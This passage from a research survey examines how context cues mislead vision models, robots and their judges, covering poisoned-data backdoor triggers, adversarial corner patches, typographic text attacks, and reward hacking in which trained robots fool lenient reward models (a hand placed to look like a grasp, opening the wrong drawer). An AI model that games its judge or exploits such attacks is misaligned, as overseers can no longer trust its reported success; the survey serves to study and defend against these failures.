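To measure how hard each behaviour is to change, the researchers also paid people to change one at a time, such as the number of calls they made in a week. People found it easier to change outgoing communication than incoming, which depends on others, and they changed their texting more than their calling. They found it easier to change the average length of their calls than the variation in length.

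When people learned how the app made its inferences, a standard prediction rule lost 23% of its predictive performance on average. A rule that accounted for how hard each behaviour was to change, and so relied less on the easy ones, lost about 8%. The experiment used people's actions as cues, although it involved no pictures, and participants could earn real money by changing what they did. A driver's posture is probably at least as easy to change as the number of texts a person sends.

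Companies often respond to manipulation by keeping their rules secret and retraining their models on newer data. In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, repeated retraining could perform poorly and settle slowly or never, because people kept adapting to the latest rule. Similarly, if a camera operator retrained a model on pictures of phones in laps, drivers might already have moved their phones elsewhere.

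### Ordinary objects as triggers

People can also change the context by wearing or carrying something. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) studied whether everyday objects could serve as *triggers*, cues that make a model give an answer chosen by an attacker. It used objects that already appear alongside many other objects in public photo collections, such as jeans, chairs and wheels.

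Jeans appeared in many photographs, but they became a trigger only after the researchers gave false labels to pictures that contained them, which made up about a fifth of the training data. Models trained this way gave the attacker's label to 68% of new pictures with a trigger. Models trained without the false labels never did. The false labels also reduced accuracy on pictures without a trigger from 79% to 72%.

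The 0% result shows that someone can't get an arbitrary answer from an ordinary model just by wearing jeans. An attacker would first need to corrupt the training data. The result doesn't show that jeans have no influence on an ordinary model, because the attacker's label had no special connection with jeans. If people in the training pictures often wore jeans beside a guitar or a motorcycle, jeans might still make the model more likely to report one.

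Once the trigger was in the model, it was hard to find. Wenger and colleagues tried four existing defences. Three caught 16% or less of what they were meant to detect. The fourth found about 65% of the falsely labelled pictures, but removing those and retraining the model reduced the attack's success by only 4% on average.

The researchers excluded human hands and other triggers related to people because these are so common that they could set off the false answer by accident. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about postures and grips. But it suggests that an attacker who wanted to control when a trigger worked would have reason to avoid common action cues.

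### Objects placed by a bystander

A bystander may be able to affect what a model reports about an object without touching the object. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) added a square to the corner of photographs and measured how well YOLOv2, a widely used detector at the time, found a particular kind of object. The square covered less than 6% of the picture and never overlapped an object of that kind.

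| Square in the corner | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| None | 76.0 |
| Plain white | 76.3 |
| Random noise | 76.2 |
| Out-of-context picture | 75.9 |
| Pattern computed to mislead the detector | 55.4 |

Only the computed pattern made much difference. It reduced the score for trains by 35 points but the score for dining tables by only 5. A single pattern for each kind of object also worked on photographs not used to compute it. In street scenes, such patterns reduced the detector's score for people from 51.7 to 34.2, and for cars from 59.0 to 31.8.

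The detector was vulnerable because distant parts of a picture could influence its judgment about an object. When the researchers changed the network to combine information over a smaller area, the pattern no longer had any effect, but the network scored only 59.6.

The attack seems to exploit the detector's wide view of the picture more than anything it has learned about which things go together, so it differs from a driver's posture suggesting a phone. The pattern did not resemble anything that usually appears with or without trains, and an out-of-context picture in the same position did almost nothing. A bystander would also need access to the detector, or a good substitute, to compute the pattern.

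Harmless objects can have larger effects on software that decides how a car should drive. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) searched for situations that would make two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, far too cautious. They found nine flaws. Seven could make a car stop permanently, one could prevent it from reaching its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop.

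In one simulation, bicycles parked beside an empty junction made Apollo wait forever. Its rules treated any bicycle near the lane as a cyclist waiting to cross, even if the bicycle was entirely off the road. In another simulation, Apollo gave up a lane change because a car was following close behind, even though that car's driver did not intend to move into the same lane.

The software wrongly inferred behaviour from an object's location because it followed rules that programmers had written, rather than patterns learned from data. Eight of the nine flaws in these rules came from overly cautious settings or logic. Wan and colleagues' findings therefore show that context can mislead a driving system, but they don't measure how strongly learned models rely on context.

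They also tested one flaw with a real car. For safety, a person drove it past a cardboard box and a bin in a car park, and the researchers then gave Autoware the recorded sensor data. The software located both objects correctly but decided to stop at every moment of the recording. The error came after object recognition, so better recognition would not have fixed it.

### Text in the picture

Writing a label takes less work than computing a pattern and requires much less knowledge of the model. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) showed that handwritten labels on everyday objects often changed how CLIP, which matches pictures with text, classified them. They called this a *typographic attack*.

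Adding printed words to photographs also changed CLIP's judgments. In a test on 1,000 photographs, the word "trash" made CLIP report a waste container in 95% of them, and "shark" made it report a great white shark in 62%. In one example, repeating the word "pizza" over a picture of a chihuahua raised the model's probability for pizza to about 84% and lowered its probability for chihuahua from 17.5% to 1.5%.

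CLIP had to choose one label, so it couldn't answer that the picture showed a dog with "pizza" written over it. Some of the errors may come from ambiguity about whether to name the object or the writing. Newer models can answer in sentences and follow instructions about which part of a picture to describe, but misleading text still affects many of them.

*When Text Hijacks Vision* (Qi, Cui et al., 2026) introduced a benchmark of 6,057 video samples. Each has text that contradicts the video, text that matches it, or no added text. In one video, a person is securing wooden beams, but the text describes someone cutting metal. The model answers a question about the video by choosing from four options.

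The table shows accuracy when the text contradicts the video, with overall accuracy in brackets. Each column is one of the three collections the videos came from.

| Model | LLaVA-Video | VideoMME | TemporalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% (74%) | 60% (60%) | 62% (63%) |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 50% (55%) | 43% (54%) | 27% (42%) |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 28% (50%) | 35% (50%) | 16% (38%) |

Gemini was almost as accurate with contradicting text as it was overall, so most of its errors probably came from questions that were hard for it even without the text. The larger Qwen model was less affected by the text than the smaller one, but still did clearly worse on two of the three collections. Qwen3-VL-8B, smaller still, scored between 12% and 28% with contradicting text. Guessing would give 25%, so the 12% score suggests the text led the model to choose wrong answers.

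In ordinary videos, on-screen text usually describes what is happening, so a model that relies on it will often be right. But whoever uploads the video can choose the text. The model then needs to account for who wrote it and why, which may not be clear from the video itself.

A driver could also wear a shirt with words on it, and a bystander could hold up a sign. But Qi and colleagues put their text on every frame, so their results may overstate the effect of a sign that is small or visible only briefly.

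### Requests that imply a missing object

A user can also provide misleading context in the request itself, even by mistake. For example, asking a robot to put knives in the dishwasher implies that there is a dishwasher. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested what language models do when an object named in the request isn't there.

Twelve models received a total of 2,574 prompts based on two simulated environments. In the main tests, each prompt described a task and listed the objects in the scene, and the model had to turn the task into goals for a robot. In the hardest version, none of the objects needed for the task was on the list, so the right response was to give no goals.

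The table shows the percentage of objects in the models' answers that were missing from the scene. The results are from VirtualHome, the environment with the more complicated tasks.

| Model | Original tasks | All needed objects missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2% | 38% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4% | 53% |

Reasoning before answering did not necessarily help. Gemini 2.5 Flash included missing objects 36% of the time with reasoning on and 18% with it off. In the simpler environment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash never included missing objects, but GPT-4o still did 32% of the time.

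When Chakraborty and colleagues removed both the washing machine and the soap from a scene, models still tended to include the washing machine in their goals, but not the soap. The researchers attribute this to how often each object appears with the task in training data. But the washing machine is also more essential to the task, which could produce the same result.

The prompt in these tests listed every object, so the models, unlike someone looking at a blurred phone, did not have to guess what was there. Uncertainty therefore can't justify following the request. Even after the researchers told Gemma by name which objects it had wrongly included, 38% of the objects in its revised answers were still not in the scene.

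However, a model can include an object in a goal without reporting that the object is present. A model that writes "book on shelf" when asked to shelve a book may only be translating what the user wants. In another version of the test, the user told the robot not to bump into a printer that wasn't there. The test counted it as an error if a model included the goal of not touching the printer, although following that goal would do no harm.

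The errors can still cause harm, because a robot may act on the goals it receives. A model can also give a bad answer without inventing anything. For example, when asked to turn on a washing machine that wasn't there, one model turned on the shower instead.

In a small experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues gave three vision-language models a picture, a list or both, with a request that mentioned an irrelevant object that was missing. The models included the object in their plans least often when they had both the picture and the list, but they still did so in 24 to 36% of cases. The researchers did not test whether robots carried out the plans.

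### How practical is manipulation?

Adding misleading text is the easiest way to change the context in real life, and it doesn't require access to the model. Goh and colleagues fooled CLIP with handwritten labels on real objects, and someone can add false text to a video without setting up a physical scene. The success rate depends heavily on the model, and Gemini's results suggest that misleading text is much less of a problem for some recent models.

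Attacks that use everyday objects can also work in physical scenes, but their requirements differ. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), Wenger and colleagues tested seven everyday objects as triggers, but they too corrupted the training data first. Finding the driving flaws required access to the software, but someone who learned of one could exploit it with a cardboard box. It is less clear whether the corner pattern is practical, because Saha and colleagues added it to digital images and did not test a printed version in a street.

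Context can also help reveal manipulation. If someone changes the pixels of a stop sign so that a model misclassifies it, the road and traffic around it stay the same. *Connecting the Dots* (2020) describes a detector that looks for mismatches between an object and its surroundings. The detector generally worked better when a picture contained more objects, because there were more relationships to check. It also detected a falsely reported object more easily when that object overlapped a real one.

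Such a check works against someone who changes the object evidence but leaves the context alone. It offers less protection against a false caption that suits the scene or a phone held in a lap, because nothing looks out of place in either case. It could also raise suspicion about a genuine picture of something unusual, such as an octopus in a farmyard.

A tool that checks for tampering may also fail if an attacker can adapt to it. Saha and colleagues trained a network to recognise pictures containing their corner patterns, and it was right 98% of the time. When they computed new patterns to fool this network as well, its accuracy fell to 6%, and the new patterns still reduced the object detector's score by almost as much as before.

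## What happens when an AI agent's own behaviour is part of the context?

An *agent*, a system that chooses one action after another, affects what it sees next, whereas a traffic camera has no effect on whether a driver holds a phone. The agent's actions leave cues in its input, and a model can rely on these cues just as it can rely on a driver's posture. If a second model judges the agent's work from a recording, the agent's movements are context for that judgment too.

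### The brake light

An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its actions. One way to train a policy is *behavioural cloning*, in which a model learns to predict what a human expert did from what the expert could see. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates a weakness of this method with two driving models. One model's input shows the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. The other model's input is the same picture with the dashboard covered. Both models predict the driver's braking well, but only the one without the dashboard drives well, because the other has learned to brake when the light is on.

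The light is an action cue, because it shows what the driver has just done. Suppose a recording has ten pictures a second, and the driver brakes for two seconds once a minute. Each picture shows the light as the previous action left it, so the light is still off in the first picture in which the driver brakes and still on in the first picture after the driver stops. A model that brakes whenever the light is on gets only those 2 of the minute's 600 pictures wrong, an accuracy of 99.7%. The light's likelihood ratio in favour of braking is (19/20) ÷ (1/580), or about 550.

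When the model drives the car, the light is off, so the model doesn't brake and the light stays off. As a result, the model never brakes for anyone. One of the two pictures it got wrong in each minute showed the moment when the driver saw a reason to brake.

A driver's posture becomes a less reliable cue when drivers change their habits, but the brake light fails as a cue as soon as the model replaces the driver. In the recordings, a pedestrian made the driver brake and the braking turned on the light, so the light was evidence of a pedestrian. When the model is driving, the light reflects only the model's own last action. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light. If fog hid the pedestrian from the camera but not from the driver, the light would be the best evidence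 of the pedestrian in the recordings, but it would be useless once the model was driving.

A swap test would expose the mistake. If someone switched the light on or off by hand and kept the road the same, the model's judgment would change but the expert's would not.

### Better predictions, worse driving

The brake light is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues ran their experiments on five simulated tasks, including the game Pong and a one-legged hopping robot. They trained some policies on the usual input and others on input that also revealed the expert's previous action. In Pong, the action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen.

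All the policies predicted the expert's actions on new recordings with almost no error. But the policies that could see the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves better than the other policies but played worse.

The researchers added this cue on purpose. As a more natural example, they cite Dequan Wang and colleagues' driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, in which only some policies received a record of the car's recent path.

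| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the expert (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The results varied a lot between drives, and the extra input might have hurt performance for some other reason. Another experiment by de Haan and colleagues gives better evidence that the previous action causes the problem. They trained one network that could work with any subset of its inputs, tried different subsets in the task, and favoured those that earned more reward. For the hopping robot and a task with a car on a hill, this search kept the inputs that the expert had used and dropped the previous action. Performance mostly recovered within tens of attempts.

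### Copying the last action

Two consecutive images show whether a car is slowing down, so a driving policy can infer from them what the driver just did, even without seeing a brake light. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls a policy that repeats the expert's previous action a *copycat*. The paper proposes that copying arises when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the model can easily recover past actions from its observations.

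The accuracy of copying therefore depends on how often the pictures are taken. With one picture a second instead of ten, copying would still fail twice a minute, but it would be right for only 58 of 60 pictures, or 96.7%. More frequent pictures make copying look better even though the driver makes the same number of decisions. They also make those decisions a smaller share of the training data, and a model learns little from rare disagreements between cues.

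A driver needs some history, for example to judge how fast another car is moving. Yet *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) lists six studies in which policies with access to past pictures did worse than policies that saw only the current one. Even when history helps, the policy may still be copying to some extent and could do better. The usual checks of training and validation error don't reveal this. In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022), a copycat car has low error on both but brakes late or not at all when it meets a pedestrian.

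### A hand that only appeared to grasp

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries different actions and receives a score, the *reward*, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. For many tasks nobody can write down a good formula for the reward, so developers train a *reward model* to supply it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, did this by showing people two clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long, and asking which was better. They fitted the reward model so that

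$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

where R is the total reward that the model predicts for a clip. The agent learned to maximise the predicted reward while people kept comparing new clips.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead held its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp. A single camera shows depth poorly, so the people judging the clips couldn't reliably see the gap between the hand and the object. They had to go by where the hand appeared to be, and the reward model learned from their mistakes. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

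Judging a grasp by the hand's position may have been sensible at first, if a hand that looked that close to an object was usually grasping it. But training rewarded whatever looked like a grasp, which could make apparent grasps that held nothing more common and the cue less reliable.

### Rewards that depend on the wrong feature

Reward models can also go wrong when nobody has fooled the judges. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used a known true reward to generate 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated tasks. They trained a reward model on the comparisons, then trained one agent with the learned reward and another with the true one.

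| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the reward model gave the unsuccessful agent's behaviour a higher reward than the successful agent's, so the reward model was wrong and the agents had not simply failed to learn.

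In the feeding task, nearly all the robot's attempts had approached the patient's mouth from the front. Say the spoon's position is +10 at 10 centimetres in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth and −10 at 10 centimetres behind it. The reward should rise as the spoon gets closer to the mouth. The reward model learned something closer to "a lower number is better", which ranks positions the same way as long as the spoon stays in front. The agent then moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head, where the predicted reward was even higher.

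Another version of this task comes closer to a conflict between an action and an object. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon near the mouth but spilled what was on it, and succeeded only 4% of the time. When the reward model could observe everything relevant, it succeeded 97% of the time. An agent that couldn't observe the food but was trained with the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time. So the robot failed because the reward model couldn't observe the food and could only reward the movement of the spoon.

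High validation accuracy did not reliably indicate good behaviour. When Tien and colleagues added random errors to the preferences, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

A correct reward doesn't remove the problem entirely. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always on the right during training. The agent is correctly rewarded for reaching the coin, but it can still learn to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

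### How often do visual judges give false credit?

Developers now often use a vision-language model to judge whether a robot has succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.50. No model scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a part is fully in place.

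One source consists of 30 scripted attempts at kitchen tasks, all of them failures. Gemini 3 Flash judged 18 of them successes, GPT-4o judged 14 and Gemma 4 31B judged 8. These numbers are unstable, since Gemini judged only 13 successes when the researchers ran it again for another experiment.

Navasardyan and colleagues also read some of Gemma's reasoning. In one attempt, Gemma reported that the robot had gripped some grapes. They appeared to be between the robot's fingers from one camera, but two other cameras showed them still on the table. Gemma also counted a bolt as inserted after the robot had carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. The researchers concluded that models tend to judge the approach more than the outcome. They had no fixed procedure for choosing examples, so this is only a hypothesis. The tendency is also not universal, since one specialised detector, RoboFAC-7B,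 labelled 28 of 30 successes as failures.

*Guardian* (2025) reports how often a model trained to detect robot failures recognised each type. The model recognised 96% of failures in which the robot made no progress and 85% of those in which it handled the wrong object. When the robot completed the action on the right object but left it in the wrong place or state, the model recognised only 61%. The model missed more failures when the attempt looked more like a finished task.

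Other small models show the same leniency. In *I-FailSense* (2025), 37% of the robot runs that Qwen2.5-VL classified as successful did not match the instruction. *VLAW* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-4B overestimated success when asked for a plain yes or no.

False credit also occurs when agents use a computer. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, asked models to judge about 1,300 attempts at tasks such as buying the cheapest product of a certain kind. One agent searched for the product and added the first result to the basket without sorting by price or checking out. The judge approved the attempt. The table shows how often four judges credited successful and failed attempts. The last column gives the sensitivity measure d′, calculated from the other two.

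| Judge | Successful attempts credited | Failed attempts credited | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% | 60% | 1.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 45% | 1.68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 36% | 1.64 |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 22% | 1.85 |

Much of the difference between the judges comes from response bias. If GPT-4.1 Mini kept its d′ but were strict enough to credit only 86% of successful attempts, as GPT-5 did, it would credit about 34% of failed attempts instead of 60%. The remaining 12-point gap between the judges reflects GPT-5's better ability to tell successful attempts from failed ones.

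The judges saw screenshots and actions but none of the text the agents wrote. A judge that also reads an agent's account of its work has one more cue that the agent controls.

Lenient judges can make agents perform worse. Andrade and colleagues used one to supervise a simulated robot that had to fit a hook into a base and then hang a tool on it. With the judge's feedback, the robot completed at least the first step in 78% of attempts, up from 68%, but completed both steps in 16%, down from 24%.

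Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, compared judges by training a real robot arm with each. Before training, the arm moved a toy monkey onto a towel in 5% of attempts and opened a drawer in 10%. Training with human judgments raised these figures to 75% and 90%. With Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model made for robotics, as the judge, they reached only 10% and 45%. Each figure comes from 20 attempts. The gap shows how much a poor judge hurts training, but not how much of that harm comes from false credit, since a judge that misses real successes also slows learning.

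### How training finds the judge's mistakes

Some reward models give a score for progress as well as a verdict. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on more than a million recordings. In a successful demonstration, frame t of T has the label t/T, so anything that changes steadily during the task predicts the label, including the position of the robot's arm. To make the model attend to the instruction, they also showed it recordings of other tasks, labelled as no progress.

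In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used Robometer to train a simulated robot to open the middle drawer. Its success rate rose by 10 percentage points, but the rate at which it opened the wrong drawer rose by 11 points. When they instead rewarded the robot for completing the task, success rose by 14 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 2.

A developer who watched the success rate would have seen nothing wrong. Robometer's overall AUC also looked good, at 0.85 for successes against all failures, but it was only 0.54, close to guessing, for successes against wrong-drawer failures. Most failures were easy to recognise because little happened in them. Similarly, including patients with chest drains had hidden how poorly an X-ray model detected untreated collapsed lungs.

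Training of this kind often penalises a policy for moving far from its starting point. Under such a penalty, the best policy has a simple form:

$$p(\tau) \propto p_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Here p₀(τ) is how often the starting policy produces behaviour τ, r(τ) is the judge's score for that behaviour, and β is the strength of the penalty. Each behaviour becomes more or less common depending only on its score. If the penalty is strong, a kind of outcome becomes more common when its average score is higher than the average for all attempts.

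The table shows the formula applied to the drawer task, with each attempt given the average score for its outcome. Setting β to 0.5 gives a change of about the right size.

| Outcome | Before training | Average score | Predicted by formula | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer opened | 17% | 0.64 | 30% | 27% |
| Only the wrong drawer opened | 14% | 0.61 | 23% | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 47% | 48% |

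Both ways of opening a drawer become more common, and attempts that achieve little become rarer. The robot doesn't need to intend to deceive the judge or even know about it, whereas a driver who lowers a phone to avoid a fine has to know about the camera. The robot was already opening the wrong drawer by accident in 14% of attempts, and training repeated what scored well. The formula only changes how often the starting policy's existing behaviours occur, but training can also produce new ones, as when the feeding robot moved the spoon to places that were rare in the reward model's training data.

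Luo and colleagues then ran a kind of swap test. For each finished attempt, they returned the drawers not named in the instruction to their starting positions and had Robometer score the new pictures. The average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, so the movement of the wrong drawer had accounted for most of the original score. When they trained the robot with the new scores, wrong-drawer failures rose by only 2 points.

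The formula also predicted where the problem would occur in another task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube and leave a similar one alone. Robometer gave higher scores for taking a cube from one of the two positions, whichever cube was there. Training raised the share of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% when the wrong cube was in that position, and lowered it from 18% to zero when the right cube was there.

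The drawer policies behaved similarly on a real robot arm. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8% to 24% of attempts after training with Robometer, compared with 10% after training with the true reward. Success still rose, from 11% to 18%. The success rate would have revealed the problem only in a simpler version of the simulated task, where one training method favoured the highest-scoring behaviour so strongly that wrong-drawer failures became dominant and success fell.

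## What reduces reliance on context, and at what cost?

The robot in the drawer task largely stopped learning to open the wrong drawer once researchers put the other drawers back before scoring its attempts. They could remove the misleading cue from every picture because they knew what it was. Developers rarely know that in advance, so most methods try to change how much weight a model gives to context in general.

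### Changing the training pictures

The most direct method is to put objects on other backgrounds during training, so that the background no longer predicts the label. *ForAug* (2025) describes a system that cuts each object out of its photograph and pastes it onto its original background with the gap filled in, a background from the same class, or one from any class. Each object appears once in every pass through the data, and the pasting adds no measurable training time. The system also slightly blurs the edges of the pasted objects, because a network might otherwise learn to recognise edited pictures by their sharp edges and ignore the background only in those.

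The invented numbers for the driver suggest how many pictures a developer would have to change. The posture is right 95% of the time and the object evidence 80%. If a share r of the training pictures gets a random posture, the posture is right in

$$0.95 - 0.45r$$

of them. This falls below 80% only when r exceeds one third. With fewer changed pictures, following the posture is still the best rule in training. With more, following the object is best, and the model's accuracy on ordinary drivers drops from 95% to 80%. The real loss could be smaller, because a less reliable posture also leaves more training signal for learning to recognise the phone.

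*PeRFception* (2022) reports that replacing the background half of the time raised classification accuracy, but replacing it every time did not. A network trained only on images with replaced backgrounds can't learn what an object's usual surroundings indicate about it. *ForAug* also mixes in unedited photographs, and can increase their share as training goes on.

Postures are harder to replace than backgrounds, so a developer would probably need new photographs of people who touch their ears with empty hands.

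### Training for the worst group

Another approach keeps the pictures and changes what training rewards. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) divides the training data into groups and minimises the error in whichever group has the most:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\left[\ell(\theta; x, y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, P_g for the pictures and labels in group g, and ℓ for the error on one picture. The driver pictures would form four groups, according to whether the hand holds a phone or is empty and whether it is at the ear or away from it. A model that judges by posture gets every picture right in two of the groups and every picture wrong in the other two, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. A model that judges by the object gets 80% right in all four. No other way of combining the two cues does better in the worst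 group, but using the object instead of posture again lowers average accuracy from 95% to 80%.

In return, the developer gets some protection against changes in behaviour. The average error over any mixture of the groups can't exceed the error in the worst group, and this limit holds however many drivers lower their hands. It doesn't cover behaviour outside the groups, such as holding the phone in the lap. A developer could instead guard against every distribution close to the training data, but according to the paper, this can produce overly pessimistic models because it trains them for implausible cases.

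Someone also has to know which cue is misleading and label it in the training pictures. A large network can memorise the few pictures in a rare group, so its error on that group is low in training but high on new pictures. The paper finds that the method works on new pictures only with strong *regularisation*, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data.

### Fine-tuning on 600 mismatched questions

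Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 questions made in the same way as those in their benchmark, ORIC, but from different photographs. The model wrote eight answers to each question, with its reasoning. Each answer earned one point for being right and one for following the required format. The training then compared each answer's reward r with the others in its group:

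$$\hat{r}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If six of eight well-formatted answers are right, each right answer scores about +0.6 and each wrong one about −1.7, and training makes the right answers more probable. If all eight are wrong in the same way, they all score zero. The model therefore learns nothing from a question on which it always follows the context, and training can only strengthen right answers that the model already sometimes gives.

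The table shows the results on ORIC. The last column is d′, calculated from the two columns before it.

| Qwen3-VL-8B | Macro F1 | Unexpected objects missed | Absent objects reported | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.6 | 25% | 15% | 1.68 |
| Told to reason step by step | 78.5 | 25% | 18% | 1.59 |
| Fine-tuned | 82.8 | 24% | 10% | 1.98 |

Fine-tuning mainly stopped the model from reporting expected objects that were absent, and hardly helped it detect unexpected objects that were present. The higher d′ means that the model got better at distinguishing present objects from absent ones, and did not simply become more reluctant to say "yes". The fine-tuned model reasons before it answers, but extra reasoning alone doesn't explain the improvement, because asking the original model to reason made it slightly worse.

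A model could also improve on ORIC by reversing its old rule and answering "yes" whenever an object seems out of place. Training on ORIC's questions could teach it this, because surprising objects are always present in them and likely ones are always absent. Li and colleagues also tested the model on AMBER, a benchmark about objects that suit their pictures, and its score rose from 87.5 to 90.5. A complete reversal would have lowered that score. A partial reversal is harder to rule out without comparing expected and unexpected objects, both present and absent, in the same pictures.

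The 600 questions were also about whether an object is in a photograph, not what a person is holding, so it is unknown whether the improvement would carry over to postures.

### Separating actions from scenes

A video model first converts the frames into *tokens*, lists of numbers that each describe part of the input. Bae and colleagues argue that models confuse actions with settings partly because information about the two mixes as it passes through the network. Their model, MASH-VLM, makes some tokens by averaging over time, which preserves the layout of the scene, and others by averaging over each frame, which preserves the order of events. It then blocks the two kinds from exchanging information directly, though the tokens for the question and answer can still receive information from both.

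Bae and colleagues also changed how the model encodes a token's position. Words tend to draw more on nearby tokens, so whichever kind of visual token comes last gets an advantage. MASH-VLM adds a second set of positions that places both kinds at a similar distance from the words.

| Version of the model | UNSCENE | MVBench (general video questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Without either change | 42.1 | 55.4 |
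| Exchange between tokens blocked | 45.4 | 55.5 |
| Blocked, with only the new positions | 50.8 | 56.4 |
| Blocked, with both sets of positions | 57.9 | 57.6 |

The position codes contributed much more than the separation. Blocking the exchange in only one direction had no effect. The changes did not reduce the score on general questions.

However, the finished model is weak at naming actions in unusual places, which the average on UNSCENE doesn't show. One likely reason is that the tokens meant to describe events include a summary of each whole frame. In a video of someone boxing in a library, that summary still contains the bookshelves. Only the tokens that record differences between frames come close to isolating the movement.

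Zhu, Huang and Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Scene Shortcuts*, changed the training instead of the network's design. They inserted clips of actions at random points among unrelated background clips and trained a model to produce the original description of the action. The surrounding scenes were then useless for predicting the description. They then used reinforcement learning with two further rewards, one that encouraged attention to the parts of the video that seemed most relevant to the action and one that discouraged descriptions of the surroundings.

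Five people, working in pairs, checked the descriptions of 400 videos without knowing which model had written them.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Descriptions with an action not in the video | Real actions described |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 66.4% |
| Detailed descriptions | 28.8% | 70.2% |
| The same, with inserted clips | 25.2% | 71.9% |
| The same, with ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.5% | 72.7% |
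| The same, with both further rewards | 19.7% | 75.6% |

The trained model described more of what happened, so it did not avoid false claims by saying less. Using more frames is no substitute for the training, since doubling the frame rate reduced the original model's false descriptions by only about one percentage point.

The inserted clips keep their own scenery, so a model could find the one clip that contains a person and still guess the action from the room. Zhu and colleagues therefore tested pairs of videos with the same scene and different actions, which comes close to a swap test. After training with the inserted clips, the model got 71 of 100 pairs right, compared with 54 after training on descriptions alone, so it had evidently learned something about the movements.

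The attention reward has a similar limit, because it can also strengthen attention to scenery. Zhu and colleagues rewarded attention to the quarter of visual tokens that the model already attended to most when it processed the correct description. Only 44% of these tokens overlapped with the place and time of the action, compared with 20% of tokens chosen at random. The final model was slightly worse than the original at counting repeated movements (31.5% against 33.3%), and Zhu and colleagues found it less reliable on kinds of video that differed from its training data.

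### Crops, boxes and zooms

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a closer view helps vision-language models. Its benchmark, PriVE-Bench, pairs ordinary pictures with versions in which one detail contradicts expectations, such as the number of a bird's wings or the colour of a basketball. An extension, PriVE-Tools, keeps the question and the altered picture the same but marks the important region with a box or outline, crops the picture to it, or enlarges it.

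The table gives each model's accuracy on the two kinds of picture, then the effect of cropping or enlarging the altered pictures, whichever helped that model more. "Usual answers" are wrong answers that fit expectations, and "other answers" are mostly unclear or noncommittal.

| Model | Ordinary pictures | Altered pictures | Change in accuracy | Change in usual answers | Change in other answers |
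|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% | +4.5 | −4.3 | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% | +11.8 | −10.6 | −1.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 83.7% | 40.3% | −2.2 | +2.9 | −0.7 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 73.1% | 37.5% | −5.7 | −2.8 | +8.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 30.5% | −0.7 | +2.8 | −2.1 |

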